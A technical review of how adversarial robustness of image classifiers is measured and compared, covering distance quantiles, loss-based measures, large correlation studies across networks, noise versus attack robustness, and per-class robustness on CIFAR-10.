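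Estimating a low quantile also requires a fair number of images, because it depends on the few closest to the boundary. Kielhöfer and colleagues drew random samples of 10 to 850 images and computed a confidence interval for each network's margin. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust. About 100 were enough when they assumed that the distances follow a log-normal distribution.

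With 200 images, their formula gives a 95% interval for the 5% quantile that runs from the fifth-smallest distance to the seventeenth-smallest. With 20 images, the interval runs from the smallest to the fourth-smallest, but it contains the true quantile less than 95% of the time. There is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that all 20 distances lie above the true quantile, which makes the whole interval too high.

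The margin also leaves out misclassified images, so each network is scored on a slightly different set. A network's margin can improve if the network misclassifies its most fragile images, because their small distances are then not counted.

Exact distances would be a good reference for testing the measures in both families that take less computation. One could compute loss sensitivity, CLEVER and the Fisher score on the same small networks and check which of them rank the networks in the same order as the exact distances. Kielhöfer and colleagues use the distances only to test their own estimators, and three networks would give only three pairs to compare. A measure that passed such a test could still rank large networks incorrectly, because its approximations may be worse there.

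### Averages depend on the images

Averages have the opposite weakness to low quantiles, because images far from the boundary can dominate them. In the example above, A has the higher average distance when half the images are far from its boundary. If only a quarter of the images were far from it, the averages would be 3.25 for A and 3.75 for B, and the order would reverse although neither network had changed. Testing both networks on the same images doesn't solve this, since the shared set may contain too many easy or hard images.

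The difficulty weighting that Giraudon and colleagues propose starts from a two-class linear classifier with margin $m$. Its cross-entropy is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$, which one can solve for the margin:

$$g(\ell) = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1) = m$$

The distance to the boundary is $m/\|w\|$, so dividing it by $g(\ell)$ gives $1/\|w\|$ for every correctly classified image, easy or hard. The proposed score averages this ratio over the data, with $r_i$ for the distance of image $i$ (zero if the network misclassifies it):

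$$R_\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{g(\ell_i)}$$

A test of the idea on deep networks sorted 100 validation images by loss and compared the 50 easiest with the 50 hardest. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average distance was about 2.6 times larger on the easy half, while the new score differed between the halves by a factor of about 1.3. For LeNet on MNIST, the factors were 2.2 and 1.2. The test favours the new score, though, because the loss used to sort the images also weights them in the score.

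In a comparison on 60 images, both the plain average distance and the new score were higher for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network than for an ordinary one. The average distance was 3 times higher and the new score 6 times higher.

The remedy adds a loss to a measure that didn't have one, which makes the measure depend on logit scale. Multiplying the logits by 5 leaves every distance unchanged, but in the two-class case it multiplies $g(\ell)$ by 5, so the score falls to a fifth of its original value.

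A further problem arises with more than two classes. In general, $g(\ell)$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class, so $g(\ell)$ is zero at $p = 0.5$ and negative below it. A prediction with $p = 0.45$ can easily be correct, but that image would lower the score. An image with $p$ just above 0.5 could dominate the score.

A plot of robust accuracy against the budget avoids having to choose one number. It also shows when neither of two networks is more robust at every budget, because their curves cross. This happened with two fine-tuned networks in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. According to the loss-based search, the one fine-tuned with linear programming was more robust at small budgets, but the other was slightly more robust at 20 pixel levels.

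The same paper has a CIFAR-10 example in which measuring robustness at a single budget would hide most of an improvement. Fine-tuning lowered the share of images with an adversarial example within 20 levels only from 61.5% to 59.6%. But the average distance to the adversarial example among those images rose from 2.82 to 3.88 levels, so an attacker with a very small budget would have succeeded less often.

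### Seventeen measures on 1,344 networks

The comparisons so far involve a handful of networks. In 2023, Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, compared 17 measures from both families on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The networks differed in eight settings:

- the architecture (ResNet18 or one of two wider networks)
- the training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, or the variants TRADES and MART)
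- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
- the optimiser (with or without adversarial changes to the weights)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- whether training used altered copies of the images, extra data or early stopping, which count as three settings

Kim and colleagues computed every measure on the training images, and eight of them again on training images attacked with ten-step PGD. They wanted to know how well robustness carries over to new data, so their target was the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, both under ten-step PGD. **Their main results therefore don't concern how robust a network is**, but an appendix repeats part of the analysis with test robustness as the target.

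To compare two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of networks:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order. A value of 0.79 means that they agree on about 90% of pairs, and a value of −0.42 means that they disagree on 71%. At −0.02, they agree on 49%, which is no better than chance.

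| Measure on the training images | Loss in its definition | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, attacked images | yes | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | no | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Norm of the input gradient of cross-entropy | yes | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| KL divergence between original and altered outputs | no | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | no | −0.23 | −0.40 |
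| Boundary thickness | no | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | no | −0.13 | −0.15 |

The probability margin is the probability of the true class minus the largest other probability. Boundary thickness is the distance, along the line from an image to an attacked version of it, over which the network goes from fairly confident in one class to undecided between that class and another. The last row is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

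The best loss-dependent measure and the best model statistic in the table are almost equally good at predicting either target, and both families also contain weak measures.

The measures in the top two rows correlate strongly with the gap partly because of how the gap is defined. A low loss on attacked training images means high robustness on the training set, which is the first term of the gap. Some networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but none exceeded about 65% on attacked test images, so those networks had to have a gap of at least about 35 points. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with nearly the same loss on attacked images, the probability margin's correlation with the gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13. The input-gradient norm then had the strongest correlation, at −0.35.

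These results are also somewhat circular, because the four measures that best predicted test robust accuracy were computed on images attacked with PGD, which was also used to measure that accuracy. Kim and colleagues estimated that using AutoAttack instead would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. They did compare both attacks on 30 public networks, and the gaps under the two fell almost on a straight line for 28 of them.

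### No measure worked in every setting

An overall correlation can hide that a measure works for some networks and fails for others. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time, holding the other seven fixed, and averaged the resulting correlations. The results varied widely. When only the batch size changed, for example, the correlation between the input-gradient norm and the gap averaged −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.45. They conclude that no measure gives a perfect estimate of the gap.

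Part of the spread comes from having few networks to compare. When only the number of attack steps changes, there are just two, so each correlation is either +1 or −1 and the standard deviation has to be large. But the spread is also wide for batch size, which has four values.

They then fixed one setting and let the rest vary. Boundary thickness correlated strongly with the gap among networks that had standard adversarial training. The original tests of the measure used only such networks, so their result was right for that sample, but the correlation disappears when networks trained with TRADES and MART are included.

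The product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) also correlated more strongly with the gap when the architecture was fixed (0.37, up from 0.18). The logarithm of this product lies between about 50 and 100 for ResNet18 and between 140 and 200 for one of the wider networks, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects their size. The product of spectral norms did not correlate strongly with the gap under any condition.

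The choice of networks can change which measures correlate with the gap. When only networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked images were included, the correlation for boundary thickness strengthened from −0.02 to −0.50, while that for the local Lipschitz constant went from −0.23 to 0.04. Testing a measure only on well-defended networks may therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it on a set that includes undefended ones.

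Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Cross-entropy and the probability margin again predicted the gap on all three data sets, on both original and attacked images. Kim and colleagues also describe the input-gradient norm as reliable on these networks. They highlighted measures with a correlation of at least 0.25 in absolute value, which is a lenient threshold because a measure can meet it by ordering only 62.5% of pairs of networks correctly, once the direction of the correlation is known.

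### A small gap is not the same as robustness

A network can have a small gap between its robust accuracy on training images and on test images without being robust. A network with a robust accuracy of 30% on both sets has no gap, but it is less robust on test images than one with 90% on training images and 50% on test images. In *PRBench*, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a gap of 0.0 under 20-step PGD because the attack succeeds on every image in both sets.

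The input-gradient norm is the same quantity as loss sensitivity. Kim and colleagues call it the measure that most consistently captures the gap. The correlation is negative, so networks with a steeper loss tend to have a smaller gap, but this is not a reason to prefer them.

For the better-defended networks, Kim and colleagues also ran linear regressions that combined each measure with the cross-entropy on attacked images. The regression with the input-gradient norm explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% of the variation in test robust accuracy. No regression explained more than 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

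Distinguishing the gap from test robust accuracy also resolves an apparent conflict about flatness. A network is flatter if small changes to its weights raise the worst-case loss less. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatter networks were more robust. Kim and colleagues included their measure and found that flatter networks had larger gaps, with a correlation of −0.36 between sharpness and the gap. But Stutz and colleagues had compared flatness with the loss on attacked test images, not with the gap. In Kim and colleagues' study, the correlation between sharpness and test robust accuracy was −0.42, so flatter networks were more robust in both studies.

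Stutz and colleagues also show that worst-case cross-entropy and robust accuracy can lead to different conclusions about the same training method. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less certain answers, lowered the loss on attacked test images without a similar fall in the error rate. Late in ordinary adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images rose to around 4, compared with 2.30 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Yet the adversarially trained network was still much more accurate than guessing, and most of its loss came from images it already misclassified before the attack.

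Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, respond to the finding that no single measure suffices by combining two kinds. Their index starts from an upper bound on the gap. For each layer $k$, the bound contains a term that falls with an assumed variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the weights and a term that rises with it:

$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \text{Tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$$

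Here $\|W_k\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of the layer's weights, $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on attacked images with respect to those weights, $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Choosing the variance that makes the sum smallest and adding up the layers gives, apart from a constant factor,

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\text{Tr}(H_k)}$$

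Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change the index if a compensating change elsewhere keeps the network's outputs the same, because the second derivatives shrink as the weights grow. Xu and Zhang report a strong correlation between the index and the gap during adversarial training. They also say that a larger index suggests more vulnerability to attack, but this doesn't follow from a bound on the gap, because a network that resists no attacks on either set has a gap of zero.

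### Worst-case and random changes

A measure could predict robust accuracy perfectly and still mislead someone who is concerned about random noise. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods under adversarial and random changes, using 229 networks and seven data sets. For random changes, it reports the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when uniform noise up to a given size is added to every pixel.

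The table shows six of the ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10. TRADES adds a penalty for any change in the output under attack. KL-PGD trains on examples chosen to change the output as much as possible. AT-PR searches for attacked images surrounded by the largest region of wrong answers.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct, noise 0.03 | Stays correct, noise 0.12 |
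|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 94.72% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

In these figures, adversarial training outperforms noise training even under noise. The paper concludes that robustness to attacks also brings robustness to random changes, and suggests that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed only at random changes.

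However, the noise columns exclude every image that the network misclassified before noise was added, while the AutoAttack column counts those images as failures. The paper justifies the exclusion by citing the principle that a misclassified input has no robustness, but that principle supports counting these images as having zero robustness rather than excluding them.

Multiplying clean accuracy by the chance of staying correct gives roughly the share of all test images that each network gets right under noise. The estimate leaves out images that a network gets wrong without noise but right with it. At a noise level of 0.03, the share is 93.3% for noise training, 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for standard adversarial training, so the order reverses. At 0.12, the shares are 66.4%, 44.6% and 79.5%, and adversarial training is ahead again. The earlier experiment with wide residual networks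 showed the same reversal.

The choice between the two kinds of training depends on how much noise the user expects and whether a wrong answer that never changes should count against the network. A user who expects only slight sensor noise would lose about ten points of accuracy by choosing standard adversarial training.

The paper also combines accuracy, both kinds of robustness, the gap between training and test robustness, and training time into one score. It rescales each metric so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up with equal weights. Adversarial training gets the highest total. But such a score depends on which networks are compared. Adding one very slow method would shrink the rescaled differences in training time among the others, and could change their overall ranking.

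Adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness compared with ordinary training, but the two rankings can still disagree among adversarially trained networks. *PRBench* lists seven CIFAR-10 networks trained with attacks, including the four in the table. AutoAttack and noise at 0.03 put 18 of the 21 possible pairs in opposite orders. The noise scores at that level differ by less than half a point, so chance may account for some of the reversals. At 0.12, where the noise scores range from 93.24% to 95.46%, 16 pairs are still in opposite orders.

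## Which measures rank classes correctly?

A ten-class network with 50% robust accuracy might resist attacks on half the images of every class, or on all the images in five classes and none in the other five. The average is the same in both cases because strong classes make up for weak ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network does well on average but poorly on people, so an attacker could target that class.

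Any measure that averages over images, such as robust accuracy or worst-case cross-entropy, also gives a score for each class if one averages only over the images with that true label. Distances to the boundary can be grouped by the class an image starts in or by the class it enters when it crosses.

Robust accuracy measures how often the network misclassifies images of a class at a stated budget, and distances measure how close those images are to being misclassified. Finding out which class the network mistakes them for requires recording the class on the other side of the boundary.

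### Two classes in one network

Suppose a two-class network is linear near each image, with a slope that can vary between images, as in a ReLU network. A typical image of class A has a logit difference of 2 and a gradient norm of 2. For class B, these values are 6 and 12.

| Measure | Class A | Class B | Seems more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Cross-entropy | 0.127 | 0.0025 | B |
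| Norm of the cross-entropy gradient | 0.238 | 0.030 | B |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix | 0.420 | 0.355 | B |
| Worst-case cross-entropy, budget 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.09 | B |
| Worst-case cross-entropy, budget 0.7 | 0.44 | 2.49 | A |

Class A is more robust, because an attacker with a budget between 0.5 and 1 can change the prediction for B but not for A. Cross-entropy at the original image ranks B as more robust because it depends only on the margin, which is larger for B. The gradient and the Fisher value also depend on the slope, but the network's greater confidence on B outweighs the slope's effect, so they rank B as more robust too.

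A loss can still rank the classes correctly if the budget is large enough. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker lowers the margin by $2\varepsilon$ for A and by $12\varepsilon$ for B, so the margins are equal at a budget of 0.4. Worst-case cross-entropy ranks B as more robust below that budget and A as more robust above it. Extrapolating from the gradient at the original image still ranks B first at a budget of 0.7, because it predicts a loss of 0.29 for A and 0.02 for B. The Wasserstein sensitivity of Bartl and colleagues uses the same gradient, so it would also rank these classes wrongly.

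Halving every logit changes the gradient norms to 0.269 for A and 0.285 for B, and the Fisher values to 0.197 for A and 1.63 for B, so both measures now rank A above B. Plain cross-entropy ranks B above A at every scale.

A Lipschitz bound can also rank the classes incorrectly if it uses one set of constants for the whole network. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* guarantees a prediction against perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ when the margin exceeds $(L_y + L_{\max})\varepsilon$, where $L_y$ is the Lipschitz constant of the true class's logit and $L_{\max}$ is the largest constant of any logit. If both logits in the example have a constant of 6, the guaranteed radius is 0.17 for A and 0.5 for B. Both radii are valid lower bounds, but the steep slope near B's images also reduces the radius for A, so A is wrongly ranked below B.

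### How often each class fails

Benz and colleagues found large differences between classes on CIFAR-10, even though every class has the same number of training images. In a 56-layer ResNet, the weakest class was about 9 points below the average clean accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. The pattern was similar across architectures.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives error rates for an 18-layer ResNet under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

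| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so its robust accuracy at this budget is zero for all ten classes and can't rank them. A smaller budget or the distances to the decision boundary might rank them.

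Xu and colleagues explain the widening gap with a model of two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, one more spread out than the other. Even without an attacker, the best linear boundary misclassifies more points from the spread-out class. Training against an attacker is equivalent to moving the clouds closer together, which shifts the best boundary towards the spread-out class. In their plotted example, the clouds have centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and variances of 2 and 1, and the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5. Solving for the two boundaries shows that the clean error of the spread-out class rises from 1.1% to 1.5%, while that of the compact class falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. The model therefore explains the growing difference between classes, but not why the real network also gets worse on cars.

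*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of adversarial training against five attacks on CIFAR-10. Automobile was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all twenty combinations. With standard adversarial training, the network correctly classified 71.6% of automobiles and 25.3% of cats under PGD, a gap of 46 points. The gap was only 19 points under a transfer attack, which builds its adversarial examples on a different network. A weak attack therefore underestimates the differences between classes as well as overestimating average robustness.

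Judging networks by their weakest class can also reverse a ranking based on the average. Benz and colleagues retrained their ResNet with extra weight on whichever classes were below average. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

### How near each class lies to failure

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley et al., 2020) uses distances to the boundary to plot robust accuracy against the budget for each group of images. The area under a group's curve is the group's average distance, counting misclassified images as zero, so the same plot shows both measures.

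Average distance to the boundary and error rate under attack can rank classes differently, just as they can rank networks differently. In Xu and colleagues' two-cloud example, with the adversarially trained boundary, points in the spread-out class lie 3.1 from the boundary on average, and points in the compact class lie 2.6 from it. But the attacker can cause errors on 4.7% of the spread-out class and 3.1% of the compact class. The spread-out class has more points far from the boundary, which raise its average distance, and also more points close to the boundary.

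Groups need not be the classes that the network predicts. Nanda and colleagues also divided a set of face photographs by the race and gender labels that came with it, and tested networks that estimate a person's age group. Photographs labelled "black" tended to lie closer to the boundary than the rest in every network they tested. (They regard estimating age from a face as a flawed task and use it only to show that such differences exist.)

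They tested how well attacks estimate these differences on linear classifiers, for which they could calculate exact distances. For each of 151 groups, they checked whether it was more or less robust than the others. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack each agreed with the exact answer for 125 groups. Randomized smoothing, which computes a guaranteed radius for a version of the classifier that averages its answers over noisy inputs, agreed for 101. Random guessing would agree for about 75. DeepFool's 26 disagreements are surprising because its distance formula is exact for a linear classifier.

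Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, offer a score for each class that needs neither attacks nor gradients. They take an existing measure, the GREAT Score, and average it separately over each class. At a single image it is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k,\; 0\Big\}$$

where the probabilities come from a softmax, or from a sigmoid applied to each logit. Shah and colleagues describe $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the $L_2$ distance to the boundary. But like the ratio of Lassance and De Bock, the formula ignores the slope, so it can't be a lower bound for every network. With softmax, the images from classes A and B score 0.95 and 1.25, while their distances are 1 and 0.5. The score for B is two and a half times the true distance, and the classes are again in the wrong order.

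Among 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, cat had the lowest score in 13 and dog in the other four, while automobile had the highest in ten. Shah and colleagues also report that networks with higher average scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a conflict between robustness and fairness. Relative to the average, however, inequality in their data is lower in the networks with the highest average scores. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all classes score the same, is at most 0.142 in the top five networks and at least 0.177 in the other twelve. Much of the growth in the gap may come from all the scores being larger.

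### Which class it becomes

Song, Wang and Li (2019), in *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, recorded where each image ended up as well as how far it had to move. They took 1,500 training images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 and moved each one in small steps along hundreds of random directions until the prediction changed. The average distances form a mean margin matrix with entries

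$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_{ij}} \sum_{i \to j} \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the distance moved in one search, and the sum covers the $N_{ij}$ searches that started in class $i$ and first changed to class $j$. A small $m_{ij}$ with a large $N_{ij}$ means that images of class $i$ often turn into class $j$ after a short move.

The classes were very unequal. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 45% of the searches ended in "bird" and 26% in "frog", but only 0.02% in "horse". Song and colleagues suggest that some classes occupy a much larger part of the space of possible images. They summarise each class with a class robustness ratio:

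$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j m_{ji} N_{ji}}{\sum_j m_{ij} N_{ij}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the total distance of the searches that ended in class $i$, and its denominator is the total distance of those that started there. A class counts as robust if its ratio is above 1 and vulnerable if it is below 1. In the ordinary network, the ratio was 14.0 for bird, 0.011 for automobile and 0.002 for horse.

The name is misleading because moving a class's own images farther from the boundary increases the denominator and lowers the ratio. In the example with classes A and B, A's images are twice as far from the boundary as B's, but with equal numbers of searches in comparable directions, A has a ratio of 0.5 and B has a ratio of 2.

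The table compares three scores on CIFAR-10: accuracy under PGD from Tian and colleagues, the GREAT Score from Shah and colleagues for the network with the highest robust accuracy in their set, and the ratio from Song and colleagues. The scores come from three different networks, all adversarially trained.

| Class | Accuracy under PGD | GREAT Score | Class robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 0.616 | 0.007 |
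| Truck | 66.8% | 0.582 | 0.497 |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 0.528 | 0.066 |
| Ship | 63.1% | 0.553 | 0.031 |
| Horse | 59.5% | 0.562 | 0.299 |
| Frog | 57.4% | 0.441 | 25.46 |
| Bird | 39.1% | 0.373 | 1.768 |
| Dog | 38.6% | 0.368 | 0.013 |
| Deer | 36.7% | 0.341 | 1.240 |
| Cat | 25.3% | 0.283 | 0.104 |

The GREAT Score ranks the classes almost exactly as PGD does, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This is limited evidence for the score, because the same classes are difficult for nearly every CIFAR-10 network, and almost any score that falls with difficulty would produce a similar order. The class robustness ratio ranks automobile last, and its rank correlation with accuracy under PGD is −0.33, which could easily be due to chance with only ten classes.

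The ratio seems to reflect which class the network tends to predict when an image has changed a lot. Benz and colleagues saw something similar when Gaussian noise cut a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%. Accuracy on frogs was far higher than on any other class, and the network labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs. A high score for frogs under noise therefore doesn't mean that the network recognises them especially well.

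Song and colleagues used the ratio to decide which classes needed more retraining. They generated examples from up to 150 images in each low-ratio class and from 20 in each high-ratio class. On CIFAR-10, the sum of the entries in the margin matrix rose from 2,035 to 4,634, compared with 3,307 when they ignored the ratios. But the classes didn't become much more equal. On MNIST, the digits 3 and 4 went from the highest ratios, around 7, to the lowest, below 0.01.

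For deliberate attacks, a count of the wrong labels is easier to interpret. Tian and colleagues attacked 1,000 cat images, and the network still recognised 262. It labelled 254 of the other 738 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, and 87% of the wrong labels were animals. However, an attack that uses its whole budget may push an image past the nearest class, so these counts don't necessarily show which boundary is closest.

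*Balance Adversarial Training*, as *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes it, treats the two ends of a mistake as separate kinds of fairness. Source-class fairness concerns how easily an attacker can move images out of a class, and target-class fairness concerns how often they end up in it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports another statistic for each class, the entropy of the labels of nearby adversarial examples. If a share $q_j$ of these examples has label $j$, the entropy is

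$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j$$

The measure is zero if every nearby example has the same wrong label and, with ten classes, 2.20 if all nine wrong labels are equally common. For Tian and colleagues' counts for cats, it is 1.84, so the errors are fairly spread out even though dog is the most common wrong label.

### What can distort a comparison between classes

Clean accuracy is the most obvious problem, because robust accuracy counts an image as a failure even if the network misclassifies it without an attack. Xu and colleagues split the error under attack into the clean error and a "boundary error", the share of images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. In their figures, the boundary error is 47.9% for cats and 28.2% for cars. Clean error accounts for 28.7 points of the 48.4-point gap in total error between the two classes.

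That split understates the difference in robustness, because only images classified correctly before the attack can contribute to the boundary error, and fewer cats than cars meet that condition. Among these images, the attack succeeds on 73% of cats and 30% of cars. The gap is this large even though leaving out the misclassified images removes the most difficult cats, which should make the class look more robust.

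Clean accuracy can affect the GREAT Score just as much, because a sample scores zero whenever the network's original prediction is wrong. Shah and colleagues report two ImageNet networks in which one class scored 0.000, and describe the class as having no certified robustness. An average that low means the network misclassified almost all the samples of that class, or got them right by a negligible margin.

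Similar classes also affect each other's scores. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) finds that the features of cats lie closer to those of dogs, birds and deer than to those of automobiles and trucks. ROBY's distances between class centres could measure this. Tian and colleagues removed all the dogs from the training set and retrained the network. Of 200 cat images that had previously been misclassified as dogs under attack, 119 became robust. In another test, they reduced the weight on robustness for dogs only. Robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats. A class's score therefore depends partly on the other classes in the data set, so scores on cats aren't comparable between a network that has to tell cats from dogs and one that doesn't.

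Image backgrounds also affect robustness. Replacing the background of every cat image with plain white raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, but raised clean accuracy only from 71.0% to 74.2%.

The number of test images also limits how reliably a measure can rank classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points on robust accuracy. This margin is small enough to separate cats from deer in the table, but not dogs from birds. For the GREAT Score, Shah and colleagues prove that all ten class averages are within 0.069 of their true values with 95% probability. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images per class, the same formula gives an error bound of 0.41 on a scale that ends at 1.25.

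Chance has a larger effect when we pick out the worst of many classes. If every ImageNet class had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the worst class would typically score about 28% and the best about 72% by chance alone. However, Tian and colleagues found a gap of up to 80 points among 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, much larger than the 20 to 25 points or so that chance would usually produce.

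Confidence can also differ between classes, which affects attacks that use cross-entropy. Tian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were less confident about animals than about vehicles, and least confident about deer and cats. They multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the attack's loss, much as Hitaj and colleagues did, and measured the effect on each class. The effect was largest in a network that was unusually unconfident about every class. With a factor of 50, its robust accuracy fell by 7.5 points on automobiles, 16.9 on cats and 24.9 on deer.

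The rescaled attack changed the order of the classes. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 47.9% on deer and 41.0% on birds, so deer seemed more robust. Under the rescaled attack, accuracy was 23.0% on deer and 33.3% on birds, and these lower figures are the better estimates. Ordinary PGD had overestimated robustness most for two of the weakest classes.
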